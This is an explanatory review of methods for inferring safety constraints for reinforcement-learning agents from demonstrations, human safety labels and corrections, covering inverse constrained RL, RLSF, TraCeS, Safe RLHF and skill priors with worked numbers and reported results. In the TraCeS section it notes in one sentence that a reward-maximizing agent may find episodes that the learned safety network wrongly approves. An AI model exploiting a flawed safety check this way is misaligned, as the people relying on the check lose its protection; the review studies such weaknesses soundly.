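When an agent gets no signal of how unsafe each action is, demonstrations by people who already do the task safely may still help. A delivery driver who could save two minutes by cutting through a school car park, but never does, is probably obeying a rule against it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning automates this reasoning by looking for rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but did not, and inferring a constraint that forbids it. The expert doesn't have to state the rule, and nobody has to label individual actions as safe or unsafe.

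### How a detour reveals a forbidden cell

Most later work builds on a calculation by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It starts with a model of the environment, a known reward and no constraint. It assumes that experts usually, but not always, choose high-reward routes, so that the probability of a route ξ is proportional to e^R(ξ), where R(ξ) is its total reward. A constraint K deletes every route that breaks it, and the remaining routes share the probability. If K allows all N demonstrated routes, their joint probability is

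P(ξ₁, …, ξ_N | K) = e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N) / Z(K)ᴺ,

where Z(K) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over every route that K allows. If K forbids any demonstrated route, the probability is zero. The rewards of the demonstrations do not depend on K, so the most likely constraint is the one that makes Z(K) smallest without deleting a demonstration.

Suppose a robot has to cross this room, moving up, down, left or right, and each move costs 2 points:

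| T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | Goal |
| U1 | U2 | U3 | U4 |

The direct route through A and B takes three moves and has a reward of −6. Another 12 routes take five moves without entering any cell twice, for a reward of −10 each. If we ignore longer routes, an expert with no constraint would take the direct route 82% of the time and each detour 1.5% of the time. Now suppose the expert goes along the top row, from T1 to T4, and avoids both A and B.

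| Forbidden cells | Routes left | Probability of the expert's route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 1.5% |
| A | 4 | 25% |
| B | 4 | 25% |
| A and B | 2 | 50% |
| A, B and the bottom row | 1 | 100% |

The detour is strong evidence that A or B is forbidden. As the last row shows, forbidding everything the expert did not visit always gives the highest probability, so choosing constraints by probability alone would forbid too much. Scobee and Sastry therefore add one constraint at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the routes with the highest total predicted probability, and stop when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed routes.

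In a test on a 9-by-9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations, the method found most of the constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the goal would not make that move anyway, so its absence was not evidence of a ban. When the method had fewer than ten demonstrations and a stopping rule that accepted weak constraints, many of the constraints it inferred were false. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The method correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also marked three cells as forbidden that were not part of the obstacle.

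*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar et al., 2020) extended the approach from small grids to continuous movement. Methods of this kind alternate between training a policy under the current estimate of the constraint and updating the estimate to account for the remaining differences between that policy and the expert. Training the policy usually requires interaction with the environment, and early policies will often break the true constraint because the learner has not inferred it yet. These violations are harmless in a simulator, but training on a real road could cause the violations that the method is meant to prevent.

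### What the demonstrations leave open

In the example, one detour cannot show whether A or B is the forbidden cell. More demonstrations can help. If only A were forbidden, half of the remaining routes would pass through B, so the chance of ten experts all avoiding B would be 1 in 1,024. Demonstrations of different tasks help too, since a robot travelling from T2 to U2 would normally go straight through A. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, by Kim, Swamy and colleagues, uses demonstrations of varied tasks in this way. Its example is a kitchen robot that should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table.

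A learner that assumes the wrong reward can infer a constraint that does not exist. Suppose the expert earns 5 points for collecting a parcel at T3. The route along the top then has a reward of −5, which is better than the direct route, so the expert would take it even if nothing were forbidden. A learner that does not know about the parcel will conclude that A or B is off limits. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour. Most methods therefore assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest constraint that fits the demonstrations.

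A missed constraint is usually more dangerous than a false one. The ban on diagonal moves made no difference in Scobee and Sastry's task, but an agent with a different goal might have a reason to break it. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) address this uncertainty with an algorithm that balances staying close to the demonstrations against seeking higher rewards through steps that might be unsafe.

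Demonstrations also cannot distinguish a ban on accidents from a ban on reaching positions where an accident is unavoidable. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, point out that a driver who never hits a tree also never gets into a position where hitting the tree is inevitable, so both bans allow the same demonstrations. They prove that, under idealised conditions, the inference recovers the second, broader ban. They then trained on about 200 simulated demonstrations from each of two vehicles avoiding the same round obstacle. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the less agile vehicle.

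A constraint learned from one vehicle may be wrong for another. At 20 metres per second, a lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, and a car that brakes at 8 needs 25. A constraint learned from the lorry would make the car start braking at twice the necessary distance. A constraint learned from the car would allow the lorry to be 40 metres from an obstacle at that speed, which is too close to stop. A learner that plans ahead could detect the coming collision, but a safety check that uses only the current state would not.

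### Demonstrators with unknown rewards

Real drivers have different destinations and preferences, and nobody knows their rewards exactly. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't need them. It describes each policy by its features, measurable quantities such as the time spent above the speed limit. The vector f(π) gives the expected total of each feature over an episode under policy π, with later steps weighted slightly less. The method assumes that cost is a weighted sum of these totals, C(π) = w · f(π), with unknown weights w, and that every demonstrated policy is within the same unknown budget b.

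Take two demonstrated policies, π₁ and π₂, and any policy π whose feature totals are a mixture of theirs, f(π) = p f(π₁) + (1 − p) f(π₂), with p between 0 and 1. Then

C(π) = w · f(π) = p C(π₁) + (1 − p) C(π₂)

≤ p b + (1 − p) b = b.

So π is safe too, even though w and b are unknown. The same proof works for any number of demonstrations and constraints. The set of all mixtures is called the convex hull. If each demonstrated policy is a point on paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

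For example, suppose the features are seconds spent speeding, x, and seconds spent too close to the car ahead, y. Three safe drivers average (4, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 0) per trip. Their hull is the triangle where x and y are not negative and

x/4 + y/6 ≤ 1.

A new policy that averages 1 second of speeding and 3 of following too closely gives ¼ + ½ = ¾, so it is safe. A policy that averages 3 seconds of each gives ¾ + ½ = 1¼ and falls outside the triangle. The agent can learn a new task with any standard algorithm for CMDPs, using the sides of the triangle as its constraints.

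The hull can exclude safe behaviour. If the true rule were two separate limits, 4 seconds of speeding and 6 of following too closely, then 3 seconds of each would be safe but outside the hull. But the three drivers' behaviour is equally consistent with the triangle being the true limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set can be guaranteed safe on the same evidence. Without the driver at (0, 0), the hull would shrink to the line between the other two and exclude a driver who never speeds or follows too closely, because the method does not assume that less of a feature is safer.

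Only varied demonstrations enlarge the hull. A hundred more drivers at (4, 0) would add nothing, while one at (4, 6) would add a large area. The paper gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, assuming that each demonstrator behaves optimally, rewards are also weighted sums of features, and new tasks come from the same range as the demonstrated ones. If the true safe region has four corners, 146 demonstrations give at least a 90% chance that the hull contains the best safe policy for a new task. With 20 corners, about 1,060 demonstrations are enough. The number of corners can grow very quickly as features are added.

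The guarantee also depends on the choice of features. If ice makes a road dangerous and no feature records ice, a policy can have the same feature totals as the safe drivers and still crash. One reckless driver among the demonstrators would enlarge the hull to include unsafe policies.

Lindner and colleagues tested the method in a simulated four-way intersection. The features included the car's position, speed and heading, and whether it crashed or left the road. The demonstrations came from simulated drivers with different rewards and the same constraints. There were three tests, each with five runs:

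- tasks like those in the demonstrations;
- driving straight on, after demonstrations of left and right turns only;
- traffic with very aggressive drivers, after demonstrations among very defensive ones.

In all three, violations stayed low, and with about 200 demonstrations the policies also earned high rewards. Violations were low partly because the car stood still before the intersection, earning nothing, when the algorithm could not find a policy inside the hull. The method limits features such as speed instead of copying the demonstrators' actions, which helps explain why it also worked in different traffic. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators' policies was unsafe among aggressive drivers.

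### Would a learned penalty do as well?

Inverse reinforcement learning, an older technique, infers a reward from behaviour and could handle safety by learning a penalty for whatever the expert avoids. In the intersection tests, policies trained this way usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and drove too close to other cars.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that inferring a reward can fail even with perfect data. Suppose a constraint allows each of two actions at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to toss a coin. Any reward that makes the coin toss optimal must be equal for both actions, but then the unsafe policy of always choosing the first action is also optimal. The two-street car had the same problem, since at a penalty weight of 20, taking the fast street every day scored as well as splitting the trips.

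Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argue in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is often good enough to learn a single penalty and subtract it from the known reward. Standard constraint inference has to find a cost function, a Lagrange multiplier and a policy, each of which depends on the others. But if the cost function is itself learned, the multiplier only rescales it, so the algorithm can learn the product of the two as the penalty.

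Hugessen and colleagues compared this with a standard constraint-inference method on five simulated robot tasks, with five runs of 5 million interactions each. The basic version had a significantly lower violation rate on three of four summary statistics. An improved version also earned significantly more reward before the first violation on all four. Results varied widely between runs and the two methods used different learning algorithms, so they do not conclude that penalties are always better. Most of the constraints were also simple limits on the robot's position. These do not require a policy to randomise, so the coin-toss problem would not arise.

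Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reply that the penalty saves data but may be unsafe in a new task. In their example, an expert takes a safe route that earns 1 point instead of one that earns 2 but crosses a forbidden place. A penalty of 1.5 for crossing it explains this choice, because it reduces the forbidden route to 0.5. If the forbidden route earns 2.5 and the safe route 0.5 in a new task, the forbidden route still scores 1 after the penalty, so the agent takes it. A strict ban would work in both tasks.

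In tests on four small grids, agents with learned penalties also entered forbidden cells when the task changed. The reward for reaching the goal was 2 to 15 times as large in the new task, and the agent's moves were slightly less predictable. Under the same changes, violations by agents with learned constraints fell towards zero.

Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested addressing this problem by transferring the learned penalty as a cost function and letting the algorithm find a new multiplier for each task. Yue and colleagues kept the penalty fixed in their experiments, so their results do not refute this suggestion. Their objection is strongest against a fixed penalty, which has the same weakness as the hand-set crash penalties in driving research. They also acknowledge that a learned cost function loses its guarantee when the constraint allows some cost instead of none.

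### How much data the inference needs

Yue and colleagues derived upper bounds on the number of samples needed to learn a constraint and to learn a penalty. The bound for a constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.9, the factor is 100. Comparing upper bounds does not prove that learning a constraint needs more data, but learning a penalty was also faster in their experiments.

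Demonstrations are far more informative when the designer already knows what kind of constraint to look for. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) estimated a single unknown number, such as how far back a robot may go, from one demonstration in each of four simulated tasks. The estimate was −2.98 for a running robot with a limit of −3, but −2.05 for a four-legged robot with the same limit, probably because the four-legged robot's demonstration was further from optimal.

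When the form of the constraint is unknown, the method needs much more data, but all of it can be safe. It first uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how actions change the state. In this model, it makes small random changes to the expert's actions and keeps the variations that would have received more reward than the expert did. If the expert was optimal, every such variation must break the constraint, since otherwise the expert would have chosen it. The method uses these simulated episodes as examples of unsafe behaviour, so nobody has to carry them out.

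Zhang and colleagues trained their method on 50,000 recorded steps of expert behaviour for each of five simulated robots. The main earlier method that learns only from recordings used the same steps plus 200,000 from policies that might have been unsafe. Despite having less data, the new method reduced unsafe steps on all five tasks, by 35% to 97%. The largest reduction was from 87.5 to 2.8 unsafe steps per 1,000, while reward fell by about 10%. On two other tasks, reward rose slightly, but 15 to 18 steps per 1,000 were still unsafe. These rates would be far too high if each unsafe step could injure someone.

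The method also assumes a known reward and an expert who is close to optimal. If the expert overlooked a better route, the algorithm will classify that route as forbidden.

That assumption is hard to defend in medicine. Doctors rarely chose the AI Clinician's recommended treatment for patients like the one recovering from heart surgery. This could suggest an unwritten rule against the treatment, but Scobee and Sastry's method could not infer one, because it rejects any rule that even one demonstration breaks. Other methods tolerate mistakes better. On one simulated task, Hugessen and colleagues kept violations near zero even when 80% of the demonstrations contained a violation.

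Nobody knows the true constraint behind the decisions in hospital records, so an inferred constraint can't be checked against it. A doctor may avoid a treatment because it is dangerous, because of a symptom that the records omit, or out of habit. The doctor's reward is also uncertain, since it may include comfort and side effects as well as survival. If an algorithm's reward includes only survival, it could infer a safety constraint from a decision that was meant to spare a patient discomfort.

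## Can the constraint be learned from people's safety labels?

People can often tell whether behaviour was acceptable even when they cannot write the rule or demonstrate the behaviour themselves. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. Someone watching a recording can accept or reject this without defining when a car may leave its lane. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) adds that demonstrations are hard to obtain when the robot's body is unlike a person's.

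The main kinds of feedback differ in how much they tell the learner and how much work they take.

| Feedback | What the learner finds out | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A label on every step | Which steps were unsafe | Make up to 1,000 judgements for a 1,000-step episode |
| One label on a whole episode | Whether something went wrong, but not when | Watch the episode and make one judgement |
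| A comparison of two episodes | Which is safer, but not whether either is safe enough | Watch both, even if they are equally bad |
| A direction in which to correct | Which way to change the behaviour, but not how far | Watch the robot while it moves |

Comparisons work well for learning a reward, because a reward only has to rank behaviours. A constraint also has to separate acceptable behaviours from unacceptable ones, which a ranking does not do. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also notes that people find it hard to choose between two equally poor attempts, which are common early in learning.

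### From labelled stretches to step costs

Chirra and colleagues' method, RLSF, assumes that every state-action pair is either safe, with a cost of 0, or unsafe, with a cost of 1. The designer supplies the budget but not the cost function. After each round of practice, an evaluator watches some of the agent's episodes, divided into stretches, and labels a stretch unsafe if it contains any unsafe step.

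The obvious way to use these labels is to estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the estimates over the stretch. But if each of 1,000 steps has a probability of 0.99, the product is only 0.00004, and training on such small numbers is unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its stretch and trains a classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step approaches

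p(s, a) = g / (g + u),

where g is how often the step appears in stretches labelled safe and u is how often it appears in stretches labelled unsafe. If p is below ½, the step gets a cost of 1.

Suppose a kitchen robot lifts a pot in 60 episodes and, in 40 of them, then tips it and spills boiling water. Tipping appears only in unsafe episodes, so its p is 0 and RLSF correctly gives it a cost of 1. Lifting appears in 20 safe episodes and 40 unsafe ones, so its p is ⅓. RLSF also gives lifting a cost of 1, although it is harmless.

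As long as the labels are correct and cover every step, RLSF can err only by forbidding safe steps, as it does here. Another 30 episodes of lifting without a spill would correct the error by raising lifting's p to 50/90, but a robot that has learned to avoid lifting will not produce them. Chirra and colleagues suggest that such a loop can make policies overcautious. When the estimated cost of an unsafe state is too low, the agent visits the state and receives a label that corrects the estimate, but each visit is a violation.

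Shorter stretches reduce the number of wrongly forbidden steps but require more labels. Short stretches are sometimes unavoidable. In simulated driving, an untrained policy was so unsafe that the evaluator would have rejected every long stretch, and the learner could not have worked out which steps were at fault.

To save labels, RLSF shows the evaluator only episodes that contain enough unfamiliar states. It converts each state into a short code that similar states share, and selects episodes that contain a minimum number of new codes. It selects fewer episodes as the agent runs out of new situations. In one comparison, RLSF used labels for roughly 1,950 episodes, and the alternatives could use up to 2,000. RLSF outperformed both random selection and selection of the episodes where the classifier's predictions were least certain.

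On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF achieved about 80% or more of the reward of the best run by a Lagrangian method that knew the true cost function. Violations were usually rare, though 1.9% of steps were unsafe on one task with a budget of zero. The number of labels varied greatly. It is shown in the last column below, calculated as the average number of episodes shown times the number of labels in each.

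| Tasks | Each label covers | Episodes shown | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tasks with limits on position or speed | a whole episode | 647 to 4,170 | 647 to 4,170 |
| 4 tasks with obstacles | one step | 3,368 to 7,892 | 3.4 to 7.9 million |
| 3 driving tasks | one step | 2,912 to 6,242 | 291,000 to 624,000 |

At one second per label, 7.9 million labels would take a person about 2,200 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. A script generated them instead, using the simulator's true cost function. The obstacle tasks needed labels on individual steps because the robot touches each obstacle only briefly, so a label on a long stretch does little to identify which step caused the collision.

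Safety labels collected for one robot can sometimes be used to train another. Chirra and colleagues learned a cost function from one simulated robot and used it to train a second with a different body, without collecting new labels. They left the first robot's speed and acceleration out of the cost function, so that it depended only on the surroundings. On two tasks, the second robot earned 74% and 83% as much reward as it did with the true cost function, with slightly fewer violations.

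### Multiplying scores instead of counting steps

TraCeS, Low and colleagues' method, needs neither the cost function nor the budget. A labeller says whether an episode has stayed acceptable up to certain checkpoints, and the method assumes that later good behaviour cannot undo a violation. A neural network then gives each step a score between 0 and 1, the factor by which that step reduces the predicted probability that the episode is still acceptable. For an episode of T steps,

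P(acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T.

Training adjusts the scores until the product is close to 1 for accepted episodes and close to 0 for rejected ones. A harmless step that is common in accepted episodes tends to keep a score near 1, even if it also occurs in rejected episodes. The network has a memory of the episode so far, so it can score the tenth second outside the lane differently from the first.

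The designer chooses d, the share of episodes that must be acceptable, which Low and colleagues usually set to 0.9. Standard CMDP algorithms need costs that add up, so TraCeS takes logarithms. Each step has a cost of −ln pₜ and the budget is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. For two possible three-step episodes, the calculation is:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful episode, score | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.98 | product 0.931 |
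| Careful episode, cost | 0.010 | 0.041 | 0.020 | sum 0.071 |
| Careless episode, score | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.98 | product 0.776 |
| Careless episode, cost | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.020 | sum 0.253 |

A policy that always produced the careful episode would satisfy the constraint, since 0.931 is above 0.9 and 0.071 is below 0.105. A policy that always produced the careless episode would fail both tests, mostly because of that episode's second step.

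The two tests can disagree when a policy's episodes vary. Suppose 19 episodes in 20 have a predicted probability of 0.99 and the other has 0.05. The average is 0.943, which meets the requirement. The average cost is 0.95 × 0.010 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.16, which exceeds the budget. Jensen's inequality explains why the logarithmic test is always the stricter one. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

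ln E[P] ≥ E[ln P].

If the right-hand side is at least ln 0.9, so is the left-hand side. Every policy that passes the logarithmic test therefore has an average predicted probability of at least 0.9, but the test also rejects some policies that meet the original requirement.

This extra caution can be large. TraCeS caps the cost of a single step at 7. If each rejected episode had one such step and all other steps had zero cost, the constraint would allow rejections in only 0.105 / 7 = 1.5% of episodes, not 10%. But the inequality applies to the network's predictions, so it gives no protection when the network approves an episode that a person would reject. An agent maximizing reward may find such episodes.

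### How TraCeS compares with knowing the constraint

Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks with a hidden cost budget of 25. TraCeS kept its average cost within the budget on all 12. A Lagrangian method that was given the cost function and the budget exceeded the budget on 5. TraCeS earned between 1% and 21% less reward than the Lagrangian method on 11 tasks, and more on the other.

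A second method that was given the constraint, and damped the swings of its Lagrange multiplier, exceeded the budget on only one task, so these results do not show that labels are safer than a known constraint. The main results also give average costs instead of the share of acceptable episodes, which d is meant to control.

TraCeS used between 2,627 and 8,832 labelled episodes per task, in addition to an existing dataset on which Low and colleagues first trained the network. An episode of 1,000 steps had 50 labels, one at a checkpoint every 20 steps. A person could provide all 50 by answering at most six yes-or-no questions. Because a violation is permanent, there are only 51 possibilities, since it either first occurred in one of the 50 stretches or never occurred. The labeller could start with the middle checkpoint and keep halving the remaining range.

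With only 1,000 labelled episodes per task, costs still stayed within the budget on all 12 tasks, but reward was often lower, falling by another 25% on Walker2d. Knowing roughly when a violation occurred also mattered. When each episode had only one label at the end, TraCeS exceeded the budget on two of four tasks even with 5,000 labelled episodes, and on one of them its average cost was 50.8.

A script supplied the labels in all of these tests. In a small additional study, a person watched a simulated running robot and labelled whether it fell within 150 steps. Each method learned from 100 labelled episodes in each of three runs. After training, the robot stayed upright in 66.7% of episodes with TraCeS and 50.0% with RLSF. The results varied so much between runs that this difference could be due to chance, and with both methods, far fewer than 90% of episodes were acceptable.

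TraCeS does not keep the agent safe while it learns. Most tasks took 10 million interactions, and Low and colleagues warn that early episodes may be unsafe.

### Learning from a push in the right direction

Xie and colleagues use corrections that people make before an accident. Their robot plans a short distance ahead, using a known model of its movements and a known task objective. When the plan looks dangerous, a person pushes the robot or presses a key to show which way it should go, and the strength of the push does not matter.

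The robot keeps a set of all the constraints that might be correct and plans with one from near the middle. Suppose it has to learn how far to stay from a table, somewhere between 0 and 2 metres. It tries 1 metre and the person pushes it away, which rules out every shorter distance. It then tries 1.5 metres, and another push rules out everything below that. At 1.75 metres the person is satisfied and the robot stops learning.

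Real constraints usually involve several unknown weights, so the possible answers fill a region with r dimensions, where r is the number of weights. Each correction cuts this region with a flat boundary and discards one side. If the robot always uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, each cut leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the region has an initial volume of V₀, and the answers that would satisfy the person have a volume of at least V, then the number of corrections needed is at most about

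K = ln(V₀ / V) / −ln(1 − 1/r).

Suppose the satisfactory answers span a tenth of each weight's initial range, so that V₀ / V is 10ʳ. Learning two weights then takes at most 7 corrections, but learning 20 may take about 900. The method is therefore most attractive when the designer can describe the constraint with a few well-chosen features. If the correct answer lies outside the initial region, the robot's estimate moves towards the region's edge, so the designer can tell that the description is wrong.

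Xie and colleagues' user studies used real people, unlike the tests of RLSF and the main tests of TraCeS. Fifteen students, all new to the study, taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate and a simulated robot arm to reach through a slot. They then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving. The arm's nozzle stayed sealed while they taught it, so mistakes didn't spill any water.

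| Task | Trials | Successful | Average corrections when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 150 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm | 150 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm | 75 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These numbers are far smaller than the thousands of labelled episodes used in the other methods, although the tasks were simpler and the robots already knew how to move. Most failures came from wrong corrections. A wrong correction can rule out the right answer, and no later correction can bring it back. Xie and colleagues proposed making each correction rule out less or filtering out suspicious corrections, but had not yet tested either.

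### Harm judgements for language models

Developers of language models have a similar problem, because nobody can list every harmful answer. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost model on their judgements of harm, then adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to keep the cost within a limit. People compare pairs of answers and also mark each answer as safe or unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains that each mark can be treated as a comparison with an imaginary answer whose cost is zero, which adds a boundary between safe and unsafe answers to the ranking. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that this training reduced the harmfulness of one model's answers, as scored by a learned cost model. Later work has focused on how to enforce the limit. *Reinforcement Learning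 from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the original method does not guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high confidence. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of an adjustable multiplier. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the model generates an answer, without changing the model itself.

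### Wrong labels and missing labels

Low and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by randomly reversing a share of the labels in four tasks, each with 1,000 labelled episodes. The table shows the average costs, compared with the budget of 25.

| Task | No errors | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Hopper | 18.0 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 49.0 |
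| AntRun | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
| CarRun | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

TraCeS concludes that its method is robust to moderate labeling errors. The results support this on three of the tasks, but on Hopper, getting 5% of the labels wrong was enough to push the cost well over the budget.

People's errors may also do more damage than random ones. If a labeller marks an episode unsafe at one checkpoint and safe at the next, one of the labels must be wrong, because a violation cannot be undone. A labeller who always overlooks the same hazard produces no such contradiction, and more labels from that person only make the learner more confident in the mistake.

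Labelling errors matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1 episode in 1,000 is unsafe and a labeller judges 99% of both safe and unsafe episodes correctly. Out of 100,000 episodes, the labeller correctly rejects 99 of the 100 unsafe ones but also rejects 999 safe ones. Only 9% of the rejected episodes are unsafe, so a learner that trusts every rejection will mostly learn to avoid harmless behaviour. A second opinion on each rejected episode would remove most of these errors with little extra labelling, if the two labellers make mistakes independently.

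Labellers also cannot reject a harm that never appears in the episodes they see. If a harm occurs in 1 episode out of 10,000 and they label 4,000 random episodes, there is a 67% chance that none contains it. RLSF's focus on unfamiliar states would make them more likely to see the harm, but only if the agent gets into the dangerous situation and that situation looks different from earlier ones.

Xie and colleagues' drone shows how this can happen even with attentive teachers. All its targets were higher than the gate, so the drone tended to fly too high and people corrected it near the top edge. The learned constraint matched the top edge well but left out the bottom edge. A drone sent to a lower target would probably have hit the bottom edge. Xie and colleagues recommend teaching with more varied targets, but the designer then has to anticipate which variations matter.

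### Rules in words

A constraint written in words can cover cases that no labeller has seen. "Never tip the pot towards a person" applies to every pot, kitchen and person, and requires no examples of people being scalded. The robot still has to work out from its cameras what counts as tipping and where people are. Texas's school-bus law was already in words, but the Waymo car and the remote worker in Austin still got the facts wrong. Someone also has to think of a harm to write a constraint against it, whereas a labeller can reject a harm that nobody foresaw.

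Labels could also be more informative if labellers added a short note about what went wrong, as Low and colleagues suggest. If a person rejects an episode of 1,000 steps and adds "hit the kerb while turning", the learner can concentrate on the turns. Xie and colleagues cite several methods that let people correct robots in words, but those methods change the robot's objective rather than learn a safety constraint. Neither team tested verbal constraints, so their results don't show how much such notes would reduce the number of labels needed.

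Labelled recordings could, however, be used to check a verbal rule before a robot relies on it. If the robot applies the rule and classifies an episode as safe when people labelled it unsafe, either the robot has misinterpreted the rule or the rule is incomplete.

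## Can recorded successes and failures replace exploration?

Skill learning uses recordings of earlier tasks to speed up a new one, so that a robot that has picked up thousands of objects does not have to relearn how to move its arm before it picks up another. In *Parrot*, Singh, Liu and colleagues (2020) recorded successful robot movements and used them to train a generative model, which produces new movements resembling the recorded ones. With their method, PARROT, an agent learns a new task by steering this model instead of controlling the robot directly.

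### Turning past behaviour into skills

At each step the agent chooses a number z (or a short list of numbers), and the model f turns it into an action that suits the current state:

a = f(z; s).

At first the agent draws z at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose a mug stands 3 cm to the right of the gripper, and in successful recordings of such scenes the arm moved right by 3 cm on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm. The model might then learn a = 3 + 0.5z. If any move within 1 cm of the target is good enough, every z between −2 and 2 works, so 95% of random draws succeed. An agent without the model, choosing uniformly between 10 cm left and 10 cm right, would succeed 10% of the time. If the task takes five good moves in a row, the agent with the model completes it by chance on more than three quarters of its attempts, and the agent without it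 on 1 in 100,000.

Training adjusts f to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. For a single number z, the probability density of an action is

p(a | s) = p(z) × |dz/da|,

where z is the choice that produces a. The first factor is how likely the agent is to draw that choice, and the second is how tightly f packs choices together around that action. Each action has exactly one z that produces it, so the agent can still make any movement, including one that nobody recorded. It may take a long time to find it, though. Moving 5 cm left in the example requires z = −16, which the agent would practically never draw.

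Singh and colleagues trained the model on 50,000 episodes (1.25 million steps) from a simulated robot arm. Partly random scripts moved the arm, and the researchers kept only the episodes that ended with the arm grasping or moving an object. The new tasks involved unfamiliar objects and gave a reward only on completion. SAC, the standard algorithm that reuses past experience, made no progress on any of them when it started from scratch. PARROT learned them, although it still needed thousands of trials. About 10,000 episodes worked nearly as well as 50,000.

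The recordings had to include the movements that the task required. A model trained only on recordings of grasping almost never succeeded at tasks that required putting an object down, because none of the recordings showed the gripper opening. Singh and colleagues left safe exploration to future work.

### Why good examples can produce unsafe actions

A model trained only on safe, successful behaviour can still give high probability to unsafe actions. Slack and colleagues found this when they tested PARROT on recordings of a grasping task that they had held back from training.

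Training a model on safe recordings makes the recorded actions more likely and, because probabilities sum to one, other actions less likely on average. But the recordings do not show which of those other actions are dangerous. If every recording shows a robot arm lifting an object straight up out of a box, the model may give similar probabilities to a slightly slower lift, which is harmless, and a slightly slanted one, which hits the side. The problem is worse in unfamiliar states, since generative models sometimes assign higher probability to unfamiliar examples than to their training examples.

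Adding unsafe recordings to PARROT's training data does not help, because PARROT can only make the recorded behavior more likely. Violations rose when Slack and colleagues tried this.

### How SAFER uses failures

SAFER, the paper's own method, trains on both kinds of recording. It adds a safety variable c, a list of eight numbers that a second neural network infers from a window of 16 recent camera images. Earlier images may show an obstacle that the arm now hides. The numbers have no preset meaning, and the network learns to encode whatever helps separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

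Training maximises

E[log p(a_safe | s, c) − λ log p(a_unsafe | s, c)] − KL,

where the expectation is over the inferred values of c. The first term rewards the model for making safe actions likely, and the second for making unsafe actions unlikely. The weight λ here is a setting that the designer chooses, not a Lagrange multiplier that the agent learns. KL measures how far the inferred distribution of c is from a standard bell curve, which discourages the network from storing irrelevant details in it.

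The second term has no upper limit. Reducing an unsafe action's density from 0.1 to 0.001 adds ln(100) × λ, or about 4.6λ, to the objective. Another hundredfold reduction adds the same amount, even though the action is already very unlikely. Training can therefore become unstable, so Slack and colleagues tried only very small weights (0.0001 and 0.00001) and froze the term if it began to diverge.

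The objective is derived from a limit on how often the model may give an unsafe action a high probability. The derivation turns this limit into a penalty and then replaces a probability with its logarithm to stabilise training, so a model that scores well on the objective may still exceed the original limit.

Once training ends, the model stays fixed. On a new task, the agent learns only which z to choose.

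### A limit on the agent's choices

SAFER also restricts z to a range from −η to η. Each action corresponds to one value of z, so the designer can calculate z for every recorded action and shrink the range until the percentage of unsafe actions inside it is at or below a chosen limit. For example, if the range from −2 to 2 contains 800 safe actions and 200 unsafe ones, 20% are unsafe. If narrowing the range to between −1.5 and 1.5 leaves 680 safe actions and 120 unsafe ones, the percentage falls to 15%.

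Slack and colleagues offer a proof that some range contains only safe choices. It makes two assumptions:

- every state has at least one safe action;
- the trained model gives every safe action a much higher probability than every unsafe one, in every state and for every value of c.

The second assumption is very close to the conclusion, and a network trained on a finite set of recordings is not guaranteed to satisfy it. The proof also assumes that likely actions come from choices near zero. But under the formula for p(a | s), an action can be likely when f maps many choices to actions very close to it, even if those choices are far from zero.

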